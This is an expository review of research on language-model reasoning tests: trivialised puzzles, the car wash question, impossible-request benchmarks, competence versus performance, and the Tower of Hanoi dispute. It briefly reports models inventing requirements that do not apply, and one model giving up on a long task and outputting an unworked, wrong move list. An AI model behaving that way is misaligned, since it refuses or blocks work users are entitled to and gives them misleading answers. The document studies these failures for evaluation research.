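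This question was one of 30 that Williams and Huckle considered easy for adults. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the seven models they tested, at 38%, while the first 14 people to take the quiz averaged 86%. The comparison is biased against the models, because a question was included only if at least one of them got it wrong.

Malek and colleagues turned the idea into a dataset called Unpuzzles. They took 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and changed the wording of each just enough to make the answer obvious.

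In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof tracks the differences between the group sizes. When a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, both groups shrink by one, so the difference between them stays the same. The maroon group grows by two, so its difference from each of the other groups changes by three. Every meeting therefore changes each difference by either zero or three. If all the chameleons were the same colour, the other two groups would be empty, and the difference between them would be zero. That is possible only if their difference was a multiple of three at the start, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

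In the trivial version, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. When Malek and colleagues gave this version to o1, it answered yes without mentioning these meetings. It adapted the original problem's argument about remainders, found that the remainders no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that such an island was possible. That is a mistake in logic, because the remainders can allow an all-maroon island without showing that any series of meetings produces one. The final answer is still correct, so a grader who checks only that answer would miss the mistake.

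Four people marked the final answers, and all ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Models often went wrong by repeating the solution to the original puzzle. On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave almost exactly the original solution and got the answer wrong.

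To test whether the familiar wording caused the failures, the team also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third club whenever they meet a rival. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models in this test.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, reworded |
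| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better once the puzzle no longer looked like the famous one, which is good evidence that the memorised solution interferes. But it can't be the whole cause, because o1 still scored only 59% on the reworded puzzles, which were supposed to be trivial. It scored 77% on the originals, where memory could help. Perhaps o1 recognised some puzzles despite the new wording, or reasoned as if there were a catch when there was none. Some of the reworded puzzles may also have been less obvious than the team intended.

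o3's score on these 64 puzzles did not drop when they were made trivial, although it dropped by 13 points on the full set. The two sets of scores don't quite match, because even if o3 had solved all of the other 33 originals, its 73% on these 64 would give it about 82% overall, not the 87.6% reported for the full set. Either the marking or the answers must have differed between the two analyses, so it is safer to compare scores within each one. In both, newer models do better on the trivial versions than older models do.

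### The car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and only five answered it correctly every time. A short distance is normally a good reason to walk, but here the reader has to notice that the car must be at the car wash. The question isn't based on a famous puzzle and doesn't involve the letters within words.

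Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how these two considerations combine. They took seven models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so that s is positive when a model favours walking. They repeated this for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treats the presence of the car as a requirement should favour driving to the car wash at any distance, and its s should be negative throughout.

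None of the seven models worked like that. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the car wash lowered s by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. In six of the models this was too little to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak for either errand. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, its s was only 0.9, which corresponds to a 71% chance of "walk" if "walk" and "drive" are the only two answers. Its average reduction for the car wash was 2.5, which brings s to about −1.6 and the chance of "walk" down to 17%. GPT-OSS-120B gave the requirement no more weight than some of the models that failed, even though its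 answers to this question alone would suggest that it had understood the requirement.

These probabilities describe the answer a model gives before writing any reasoning. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) examines what happens when the model has to write something first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong in all 20 trials, but was right in 17 of 20 when instructions told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. In those 17 answers, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there. When the prompt instead gave information about the car, including that it was parked in the driveway, the model was right in only 6 of 20 trials.

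Writing down the goal first may well have helped, but the evidence comes from one model and one question. Getting 17 successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate between about 62% and 97%. The instructions also came from an interview-coaching product that Jo develops.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the same instructions. Jo did not test it without the instructions, so the newer model may have needed less help. When the instructions were part of the product's full prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. Jo suspects that the lines telling the model to start with its main point caused the drop. One reply recommended walking, then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash.

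Li, Zhang and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions with an unstated requirement and tested ten models on them. In each pair, a small edit removes the requirement and changes the sensible answer, for example by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. Where the requirement applied, the models took it into account in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 96% for human raters. The raters' answers also decided which questions stayed in the test, so the human figure is somewhat inflated. Most of the misses, like the car wash one, concerned things that have to be in a particular place. The models averaged 73% on those questions and at least 92% on every other kind of requirement. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time.

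The models also made the opposite mistake. When the edit had removed the requirement, they acted as if it still applied in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 18% of trials, although it never missed a requirement that was there. A question like the car wash one doesn't test for this mistake, because a model that always recommends driving gets it right.

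### Errands that cannot work

The car wash question has a correct option that the models overlook. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that, by contrast, nobody could fulfil. One asks for a plan to carry 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres in a funnel, with at most 8 kilograms per trip and a charge of 8 yuan each time. The request gives enough figures to calculate an answer, 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out through the bottom of the funnel. Another comes from a student who plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam that is already over.

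A model avoids the trap if it points out that the request is impossible and doesn't plan or calculate as if it were possible. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, while eight models avoided it less than 30% of the time. Models avoided the trap less often when requests contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common such failures are in everyday use, so its results don't show that leading models mishandle nearly half of all absurd requests. They tested their drafts on four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the ones that a model handled correctly, and kept the versions that produced a failure. The marking is also strict. A model that warns about the funnel but still works out the 38 trips fails, even though its user has been warned. Answers in which a model identified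 the problem but still went along with the request made up 13.2% of the total for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.0% for GLM-5.1, a Chinese model.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models had the knowledge needed to avoid these answers. They removed the task and asked four models only the underlying question, such as whether an open funnel can hold loose sand. The models gave a sound answer in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. When the team kept the original request and added a mild hint that it might be impossible, the figures ranged from 60.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 98.8% for GLM-5.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and that the framing of the task suppresses it.

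That explanation is very plausible for the retested answers, but it is also roughly what one would expect given how they were chosen. In each one, the model had already detected that something was wrong. The retest left out the answers in which the model calculated without any sign of doubt, and those are the ones where it may have lacked the necessary knowledge.

The models also avoided more traps when Wu and colleagues told them to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable for the task. GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%. SaliTrap contains only requests that don't make sense, so it can't show whether the same instruction makes a model object to reasonable ones.

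The paired questions of Li, Zhang and colleagues give some reason to worry that prompting can make models apply requirements that aren't there. When they told GPT-5.4 to begin by listing the conditions that its user's goal depends on, it became no better at respecting requirements that applied, and the share of trials in which it applied an absent requirement rose from 31% to 36%. For DeepSeek R1, that share rose from 12% to 43% with a different prompt, which told it to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable.

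## Does failing an easy puzzle show that a model lacks the ability?

Language models that plan impossible errands, such as carrying sand in a funnel, can often explain the problem when asked directly, so not all of these failures come from missing knowledge. A model can also fail because the test requires something besides the ability being measured. Researchers disagree about how far these possibilities justify assuming that a model has an ability it failed to show.

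The argument for caution goes back to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. He drew it partly because people speak less grammatically in everyday life than their own judgements of grammar would suggest. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) describes how the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. Firestone also drew on research that compares humans with other animals, where an animal may fail only because it doesn't understand what the experimenter wants. He called for equally careful comparisons between people and machines.

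In an article published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily suspecting that a high score overstates a model's ability but seldom that a low score understates it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of an ability must lack the ability. They class this assumption as an anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without good reason to think those standards fit. They think it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid the opposite mistake of crediting models with human qualities too easily.

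### What can hide an ability

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires that isn't part of the ability being tested. A mathematics exam in French, for example, also tests French. Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish such demands from difficulty in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas rewriting the sums as word problems changes the auxiliary demands even if the arithmetic stays the same.

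A limit on computation during the test can also hide an ability, as when a reasoning model runs out of tokens. Millière and Rathkopf give an example that involves no written reasoning. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 can repeat an internal calculation many times before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars". With more repetitions and no other change, it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.

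The third cause is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 8 plus 7 is 3. A network could develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered. Its accuracy on new sums improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Something similar may happen when a model gives the usual solution to a famous puzzle that has been changed. But the evidence there comes from the models' answers, and nobody has shown that two mechanisms are competing.

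### Asking about grammar or measuring it

"Rachelle had bought that chair" is grammatical, and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" is not. Hu and Frank used two tests to see whether models are sensitive to such differences. In the first, they showed a model both sentences and asked it to reply with the number of the more grammatical one. In the second, they calculated the probability that the model assigned to each sentence, and counted the model as correct if the grammatical sentence had the higher one. Unlike the second test, the first requires a model to understand the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to the right number.

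The team tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than asking the question. When asked, models from two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. An evaluator who had only asked the question might have concluded that these models could not tell good grammar from bad.

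Hu and Frank predicted that the gap between the two methods would be larger for weaker models, just as extra demands tend to affect younger children more. They tested this on grammar and three other tasks, and in all four the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The trend was statistically significant in three of them, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, not the tempting $3.

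In an earlier study of six models, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) also found that probabilities nearly always gave the better results. They concluded that a model's wrong answers to questions about language are not conclusive evidence that it lacks the underlying knowledge. Other researchers had treated such answers as evidence that the knowledge was missing.

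The models in Hu and Frank's study had no training in following instructions, so answering a question probably placed a heavier demand on them than it does on a chat assistant. Sometimes, though, researchers want to measure the ability to explain grammar. The linguist Gašper Beguš and two colleagues gave models a range of linguistic tests, including working out the rules of an invented language (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Most of the models failed to analyse the rules as people can, but one analysed them much as a graduate student would. In that study, a wrong analysis counts directly against the model. Whether a demand is auxiliary therefore depends on which ability the researchers claim to be testing.

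### The same preparation for people and models

In "The doctors that the cyclist by the trees visits are old", the verb "visits" has to agree with "cyclist", although the nouns on either side of "cyclist" are plural. Researchers test a model on such a sentence by giving it the text up to "trees" and checking whether "visits" is more probable than "visit". In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) found that the models they tested did worse than chance on the hardest sentences of this kind, while people had done better.

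But as Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out, the people had completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every trial, while the models saw only the unfinished test sentence. Lampinen therefore gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla a few correct sentences to read first, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." After two short examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the people on every type of test sentence. After eight, its error rate was below 10% on all of them. A model a tenth of the size also did better than the people.

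Lampinen's checks make it unlikely that the examples taught the model the grammar it needed, which would have changed its ability as well as the test conditions. The examples shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences. Even when none of the eight examples contained a clause nested inside another, Chinchilla did much better than people on the hardest type of sentence. Lampinen suggests that the examples mainly signal that careful, grammatical text should follow. Without that signal, a model trained on the internet may make the kind of mistakes that people make in forum posts.

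Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. When people first saw the hardest sentences after their training, they did not clearly do better than chance. Only 55 people completed the experiment, which is too few to show how much they learned during it. The comparison between people and models is also imperfect because the people looked for errors in Italian sentences, whereas the models continued English ones. But Chinchilla's improvement doesn't depend on that comparison, because the same model went from failure to success on the same type of sentence after being given a few easier ones.

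### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem and found that it matched or surpassed people on most of them. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without specific training.

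Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether people and models could still solve letter-string analogies when the alphabet changed. They included a fictional alphabet in the prompt, with either up to 20 letters moved or symbols in place of letters. Anyone who understands the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" should be able to apply it to the new order. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed high, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. On more complex problems, people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet.

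In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, which reported similar results, by arguing that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet test counting as well as analogy. One of their alphabets contains the letters k w b f z t in that order and, further along, q a h v g m. If q a h v becomes q a h m, what should k w b f become? The letter m comes two places after v, so the answer replaces f with the letter two places after it, which gives k w b t. Solving this requires locating letters in an unfamiliar list and counting the steps between them. A person can do that by pointing at the printed alphabet, but language models of the time often miscounted.

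Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, which it often used to look up the letters' positions without being told to. GPT-4 had done worse than people without code, but with code the difference was no longer statistically significant. It also did about equally well with a new alphabet that could not have been in its training data. It still got 50 of the 120 problems wrong, but 23 of those answers followed a valid alternative rule, such as swapping two positions instead of sorting the letters.

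This shows that GPT-4 could handle many of these analogies under some conditions, but it doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle. GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer in the test without code, but was free to write out its reasoning in the test with code and usually did, so either the code or the reasoning could have helped. The counting explanation does get some support from ten problems that required extending a sequence by a letter two places further on. GPT-4 used code to find the size of the step in only one of them, which was also the only one it solved.

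Lewis and Mitchell also have evidence for their view. Their models were generally good at naming the letter before or after a given one in the fictional alphabets, and many of the simple problems seem to need little more than that. A model could still lose its place when it has to do this several times in one problem, so this result weakens the counting explanation but doesn't refute it. Researchers could settle the matter by printing each letter's position next to it and leaving everything else unchanged. The model would no longer need to count along the list but would still need to work out the rule.

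Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one entry missing. When the gap was no longer always at the bottom right, the models' accuracy fell sharply, while people's did not change. The need to count letters can't explain that drop. Another auxiliary demand might, since a model that writes from left to right can just continue a grid whose last entry is missing. But if we explain each failure by a new auxiliary demand, no test can count as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

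### The case for taking failures seriously

Lampinen reports an old objection to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which is that claims about competence are essentially unfalsifiable. If competence means what a system can do under ideal conditions, then failures under ordinary conditions can't contradict a claim about it, however many there are. After a model fails, its defender can try another prompt, then add examples, a larger token budget and a tool, and finally point to the one combination that works.

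The answer also depends on what counts as an ability. Someone who can add only by recalling memorised sums hasn't learned to add. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests for this kind of generality by changing the usual conditions of a task, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is written 13 because twelve is one nine and three ones. A person who understands carrying can adapt, at least with some care. GPT-4 and three other models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but the paper concludes that their ability rested at least partly on behaviour that did not transfer from the usual conditions. Millière and Rathkopf can hardly reject this standard, since they hold that competence at addition requires a general and flexible method, which a model with a giant table of memorised sums would lack. They add only that the method need not be the one people use.

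The linguist Roni Katzir doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. Hu and Levy quote his view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". They take his reason to be that a model always calculates its probabilities from the same text in the same way. A person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, but according to Katzir, extra time and resources don't help a model. Reasoning models have since shown that extra computation can turn failure into success. Katzir still has a point, because a memorised solution that interferes with a model's reasoning is part of the same model, unlike noise that distracts a student in an exam.

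The model as a whole is also what matters to most users. Somebody who asks whether to walk to the car wash isn't helped if the model would have answered correctly with a better prompt. If a company wants to know whether an assistant will handle its customers' questions, a failure on an ordinary question is direct evidence, whatever caused it.

Despite these objections, Lampinen's result alone shows that failing a puzzle doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. But the objections mean that anyone who claims the model could succeed under better conditions needs separate evidence for that.

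### How to test an excuse

An explanation that blames an auxiliary demand becomes testable if researchers do four things:

1. Name the demand before the new test, and predict what will happen if it is the obstacle.
2. Remove that demand and change nothing else.
3. Keep the ability itself necessary, so that a model without it would still fail.
4. Check whether success returns on new items and over repeated trials.

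Hu and Frank did well to predict that weaker models' performance would suffer more, because that prediction could have been wrong. Webb and colleagues named counting as the obstacle, but they changed more than one thing at once when they tested this.

The hardest part of helping a model is often making sure the question still requires the ability being tested, because help can give away the answer. In the car wash question, a prompt that warns the model to check whether its car needs to be at the destination supplies most of the reasoning. Paired questions with opposite answers, like those of Li, Zhang and colleagues, help guard against a prompt that just makes the model recommend driving every time.

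If a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", for example, because it never receives the letters, it should do much better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters. If it still miscounts over many words spaced this way, the missing letters don't explain those errors. When Rabe and colleagues supplied the letters to a small model, it counted better but still got most answers wrong, so the missing letters explained only part of its failure.

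Partial recovery of this kind is common. Lampinen describes a follow-up by Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald that tested whether models infer that a new member of a category, such as a new breed of dog, has the category's properties. A few examples improved the models' answers, but the size of the improvement depended on the model and on whether a misleading shortcut was available, so some of the original weakness remained.

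Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model. But researchers can find information in a network that contributes little to what the network does, so they would also have to change the mechanism they suspect and see whether the model's answers change.

### When repeated failure counts

How much a failure counts depends on how often a model that has the ability would fail anyway. The relevant number is the ratio

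P(failure | ability missing) / P(failure | ability present)

Suppose a model without the ability would fail 90% of the items, and a model with it would still fail 30% because of their wording. A failure is then three times as likely if the model lacks the ability. If we start out thinking both possibilities are equally likely, one failure makes it 75% likely that the ability is missing. Five failures with unrelated causes would be 243 times as likely without the ability, which makes it more than 99% likely to be missing. But if all five items contain the same auxiliary demand, the model may fail them all for that one reason, and five failures may be little more evidence than one. A hundred questions in the same format can therefore be weaker evidence than ten in different formats.

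Repeated failure is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability if it persists across new wordings and several reasonable prompts, with enough tokens and with examples of what the task requires. The evidence is stronger still if the model can do each step separately but not the whole task, and if people with the same preparation succeed. Anyone who still believes the model has a hidden ability should then have to explain what is still preventing it from succeeding.

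The evidence may then support one of three claims. "It does not do this by default" means that the model fails under ordinary conditions but succeeds under other, specified conditions. Chinchilla, for instance, failed on the hardest nested sentences without examples and succeeded with them.

"It does not do this reliably" means that the model succeeds on some items and fails on others that require the same ability, even under good conditions. For example, o1-preview could decode a shift cipher, but did so much less often when the message was unlikely text.

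The claim that a model cannot do a task is the hardest to support, because it covers conditions that nobody has tried. It usually makes sense only with limits attached, such as "without tools" or "without writing out intermediate steps". A proof that a type of model can't solve a problem within those limits supports the claim better than any number of failures, but it doesn't show what the model can do outside them. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was partly about whether evaluators had mistaken a limit of the test for an inability of the model.

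Someone choosing an assistant for routine work can reject a model because it doesn't do the job reliably, without finding out whether it has the ability. But a safety evaluator who wants to show that a model can't help with a cyberattack has to test it with the prompts, tools and computing time that a determined attacker would use.

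## What did the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi tests establish?

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. They had given the models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in increasing sizes. Some critics of language models took the results as proof that the models can't reason, while other people replied within days that the tests were faulty.

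The team used puzzles because it distrusted mathematics benchmarks. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, although human competitors did better in 2025. The models may have seen the 2024 questions in training. Researchers can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a program can check every move.

### The rules of the two puzzles

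The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the solver moves the N−1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves for N discs, then

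M(N) = 2M(N−1) + 1 = 2<sup>N</sup> − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each extra disc roughly doubles the work but requires no new idea.

In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which can't travel empty. An actor may never be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes 11 crossings.

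The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places, and Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

### What the Apple team found

The models had to write out every move without tools, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

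On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs almost every time but began to fail at around eight. In River Crossing, it failed with only three pairs, going wrong after about four crossings.

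The models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens near the size at which they collapsed, although they had plenty left. They still failed at about the same size when the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and that current methods may be facing fundamental barriers.

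Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, brought the puzzle wide attention with his *Guardian* article *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. He called it "truly embarrassing" that the models can't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi. He admitted that many people also fail with eight discs, but argued that a general artificial intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable standard, but it is different from being able to reason, since a person who makes a mistake on move 90 may still understand the puzzle.

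### Objections to the tests

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The model Claude Opus wrote most of it. timkellogg.me's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying he intended it as obvious satire, but the reply contained serious objections.

Lawsen's first objection was that the models' limit of 64,000 tokens was too low for the longer answers. A move takes about ten tokens, so the 4,095 moves for 12 discs fit in about 41,000 tokens, but the 8,191 moves for 13 discs need about 82,000. A failure with 13 or more discs therefore shows nothing about reasoning.

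The first version of the comment put the limit much lower, at six or seven discs, which would have explained the whole collapse. The calculation assumed that a model writes out the full list of moves at every step of its reasoning. Other commenters pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen withdrew the calculation and acknowledged that the models collapse well before they reach the limit. He now argued that they choose to stop early, and quoted one model's output: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

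Lawrence Chan (2025) saw something similar when he repeated the Hanoi test for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. This is a good explanation for the drop in reasoning tokens, which the Apple team had taken as a sign of a fundamental limit. But it doesn't explain the failures with eight discs, where Chan reports no such refusals.

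Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The models evidently knew the method, or at least the well-known code for it. But a model can write the program without keeping track of where each disc is after 200 moves. If the original test was meant to measure that ability, Lawsen's version removed the need for it along with an auxiliary demand.

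The second objection concerned River Crossing. According to the paper, puzzles with more than three pairs used a boat that holds three people, but six or more pairs can't cross in such a boat. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so the boat can carry only one complete pair unless it takes all the agents remaining on one bank. At best, the solver gets three actors across and sends their three agents after them. One pair must then bring the boat back, which leaves two pairs on the far side. If there were five pairs at the start, the near bank now has three agents, who can cross together, but if there were six, it has four, which is too many for the boat.

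Lawsen complained that models scored zero for correctly recognising these cases as unsolvable, but he gave no example of a model recognising this. Chan later accepted in the discussion under his post that the Apple team might have used a larger boat for these cases without making this clear. Either way, nobody could rely on the published results for six or more pairs.

### The revised paper

Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 discs and the river-crossing results for six or more pairs. They say the removed crossings need a larger boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they do not call them unsolvable. They argue that their conclusion is unaffected because most models already fail with three pairs, a solvable case with a short answer.

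They also reported where the first mistake occurs. It typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves with ten discs, and after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves with eight. A model that makes an illegal move that early has not failed because it ran out of tokens. The eight-disc result is stronger evidence, because with ten discs the model may have given up on working out the moves, as Chan observed, and a list written without working them out would also go wrong early.

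The revision is less convincing about the experiment in which the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. Chan argues that the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so being told made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the method didn't help with Checker Jumping either, which is less famous. But the method they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries possible moves and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have to find the solution, and could easily need more steps than the solution contains. So we can't conclude from the Checker Jumping result that the models fail even when they only have to carry out known steps.

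### A replication with one model

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials for each setting. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from as few as four discs, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without finishing.

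This is good evidence against output length as the main cause. But there were only ten trials, and even if all ten failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 30%. Solving the puzzle in stages also shortens each answer but not the puzzle, so the model still has to make 255 correct moves in a row.

Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Repeating it gets all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where Gemini had its lowest success rates despite using the most tokens. The routine doesn't work with a boat for three, which can get at most five pairs across.

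Puzzle size was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, at least when comparing puzzles with different boat capacities. Not all reasoning models failed on small crossings. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve.

### How small errors add up

A single wrong move can make a long solution fail. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with seven discs and then put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. Its answer later described the puzzle as finished after 63 moves, which is the right number for six discs but not for seven.

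Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of its earlier moves. Its chance of completing M moves without a mistake is then p<sup>M</sup>. The table shows this chance for two error rates that sound low.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of success at 99.9% accuracy per move | Chance of success at 99% accuracy per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
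| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | below 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | below 0.01% |

An extra disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. Accuracy can therefore fall very quickly as discs are added, even if the model's error rate per move and its understanding of the puzzle stay the same. We should expect a sudden collapse from almost any solver that makes occasional mistakes and can't correct them.

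But a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple team's data. At a constant rate, a model should get through its first 50 moves equally often with ten discs and with twelve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The results for smaller puzzles don't fit either. If the first mistake with eight discs comes after 40 to 50 moves, the model gets roughly 2% of its moves wrong. At that rate, it would fail the five-disc puzzle nearly half the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. The model must be making more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, perhaps partly because it stops working carefully when the answer looks too long.

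Random token choice is not the main cause of the collapse. When the Apple team made DeepSeek R1 always choose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight discs, whereas with the usual random sampling it still solved 18.2% of attempts at that size. Compounding errors remain a possible explanation, because a model can also make mistakes in calculating which token is most probable.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies build up inside the model as a task gets longer. Nothing visible happens until they pass a threshold, and then the model writes a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of different directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

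a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 79% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli's curve therefore stays high for longer and then drops more steeply.

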